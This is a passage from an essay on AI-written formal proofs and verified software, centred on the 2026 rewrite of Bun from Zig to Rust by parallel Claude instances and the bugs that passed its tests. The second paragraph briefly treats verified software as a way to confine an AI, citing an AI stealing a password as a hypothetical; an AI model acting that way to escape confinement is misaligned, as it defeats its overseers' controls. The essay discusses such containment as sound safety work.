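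His question about the machine does apply, because a proof that min(100, 5 × (20 − t)) never exceeds 100 doesn't help if a supplier has installed a different formula.

Some requirements concern only the code, such as a limit on the heater's power, but a limit on the room's temperature also depends on the world outside the program. Other requirements seem to be only about software but involve more than the program itself. For example, a proof can show that a program sends only messages of a certain form, but it cannot show that none of them will trigger an undiscovered bug in someone else's server unless the proof's model includes that server.

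The most dependable use of AI-written proofs is to make ordinary software secure, including the software that confines an AI. Tegmark and Omohundro put preventing break-ins near the top of their list. Ammann thinks verified software could end the contest between attackers and defenders, which is too optimistic because attackers can also trick people or exploit the hardware. Verified software would still be a large gain, and it doesn't require a model of biology or society. Hatfield-Dodds also likes AI-built verified software, but says it can't replace work on making AI systems safe. That seems right, since a verified operating system that prevents an AI from stealing a password can't stop it from giving bad advice to someone who asks.

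### Choosing a language when an AI does the writing

Strict languages have traditionally taken programmers more time because the compiler rejects code that would probably have worked, and they have to add types or reorganize the program until it passes. If an AI does this work, programmers spend less time on it, and the AI can use each error message to guide its next attempt. Helm's advice to use languages that help with proof would then be easier to follow than it was in 2013.

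The strongest example from 2026 is Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, which, like C, makes programmers manage memory by hand. Bun kept crashing or leaking memory because its code used memory after releasing it or never released it. Rust's compiler rejects most code that uses memory after its release, and cleanup is automatic. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says compiler errors give better feedback than a style guide that people have to remember to follow.

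Sumner estimated that rewriting Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig by hand would have taken three engineers about a year. In May 2026 he had Claude do it in 11 days. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and at least two others checked each copy's code for faults. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Anthropic owns Bun, and Sumner used one of its unreleased models, so the company had an interest in a good result. But the new version is in real use. Sumner says that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has run on it since June, and Willison (2026), an independent programmer, found supporting evidence in his own copy of the tool.

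Sumner writes that until very recently, choosing a language was "a one-way decision" for a project like Bun. If that is no longer true, it matters less whether the builders of the first self-modifying AI start in a language suited to proof. They could begin in Python and move the critical parts to a stricter language later. They could also write those parts in a language made for proof and translate them into another to run, as VCG does with verified Dafny and Rust, but they would then have to trust the translator too.

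Bun was an unusually good candidate, though. Its tests make more than a million checks, and because they are written in TypeScript, they didn't depend on the program's own language. Without such tests, Sumner would have had little way of knowing whether the new program behaved the same as the old one. Stricter languages are also still harder for AI. Lean, whose types can express a complete specification, had the lowest success rate of the three languages in the vericoding results.

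Passing tests also doesn't prove that a port is correct. The Rust version passed every test before Sumner adopted it, but it introduced 19 known errors, all since fixed. One involved a function that the Zig code called inside an assertion, a statement that something should be true at that point. Zig always ran the function, but the Rust version used a kind of assertion that the compiler removes from the released program, along with the function call inside it. The function added a file to a list that Bun needs for updating web pages while programmers edit them, so that feature sometimes failed for users but worked in the developers' own test builds.

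Rust's compiler proves that code that passes its checks is free of certain memory errors. But about 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer is responsible for some of those checks, often because the code calls a library written in C or C++. A mistake in one of these blocks can corrupt memory that the rest of the program uses. Bun's types also don't express what the program as a whole is supposed to do.

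A proof in the style of seL4 could have shown that every behaviour of the Rust version was also a possible behaviour of the Zig version. That would have caught the missing function call, if somebody had first formally defined both languages. It would not have made Bun correct, because a faithful port keeps the old program's mistakes, and this one copied at least one from Zig, an off-by-one error in a list index. Finding that kind of mistake by proof would require a written specification of what Bun should do.
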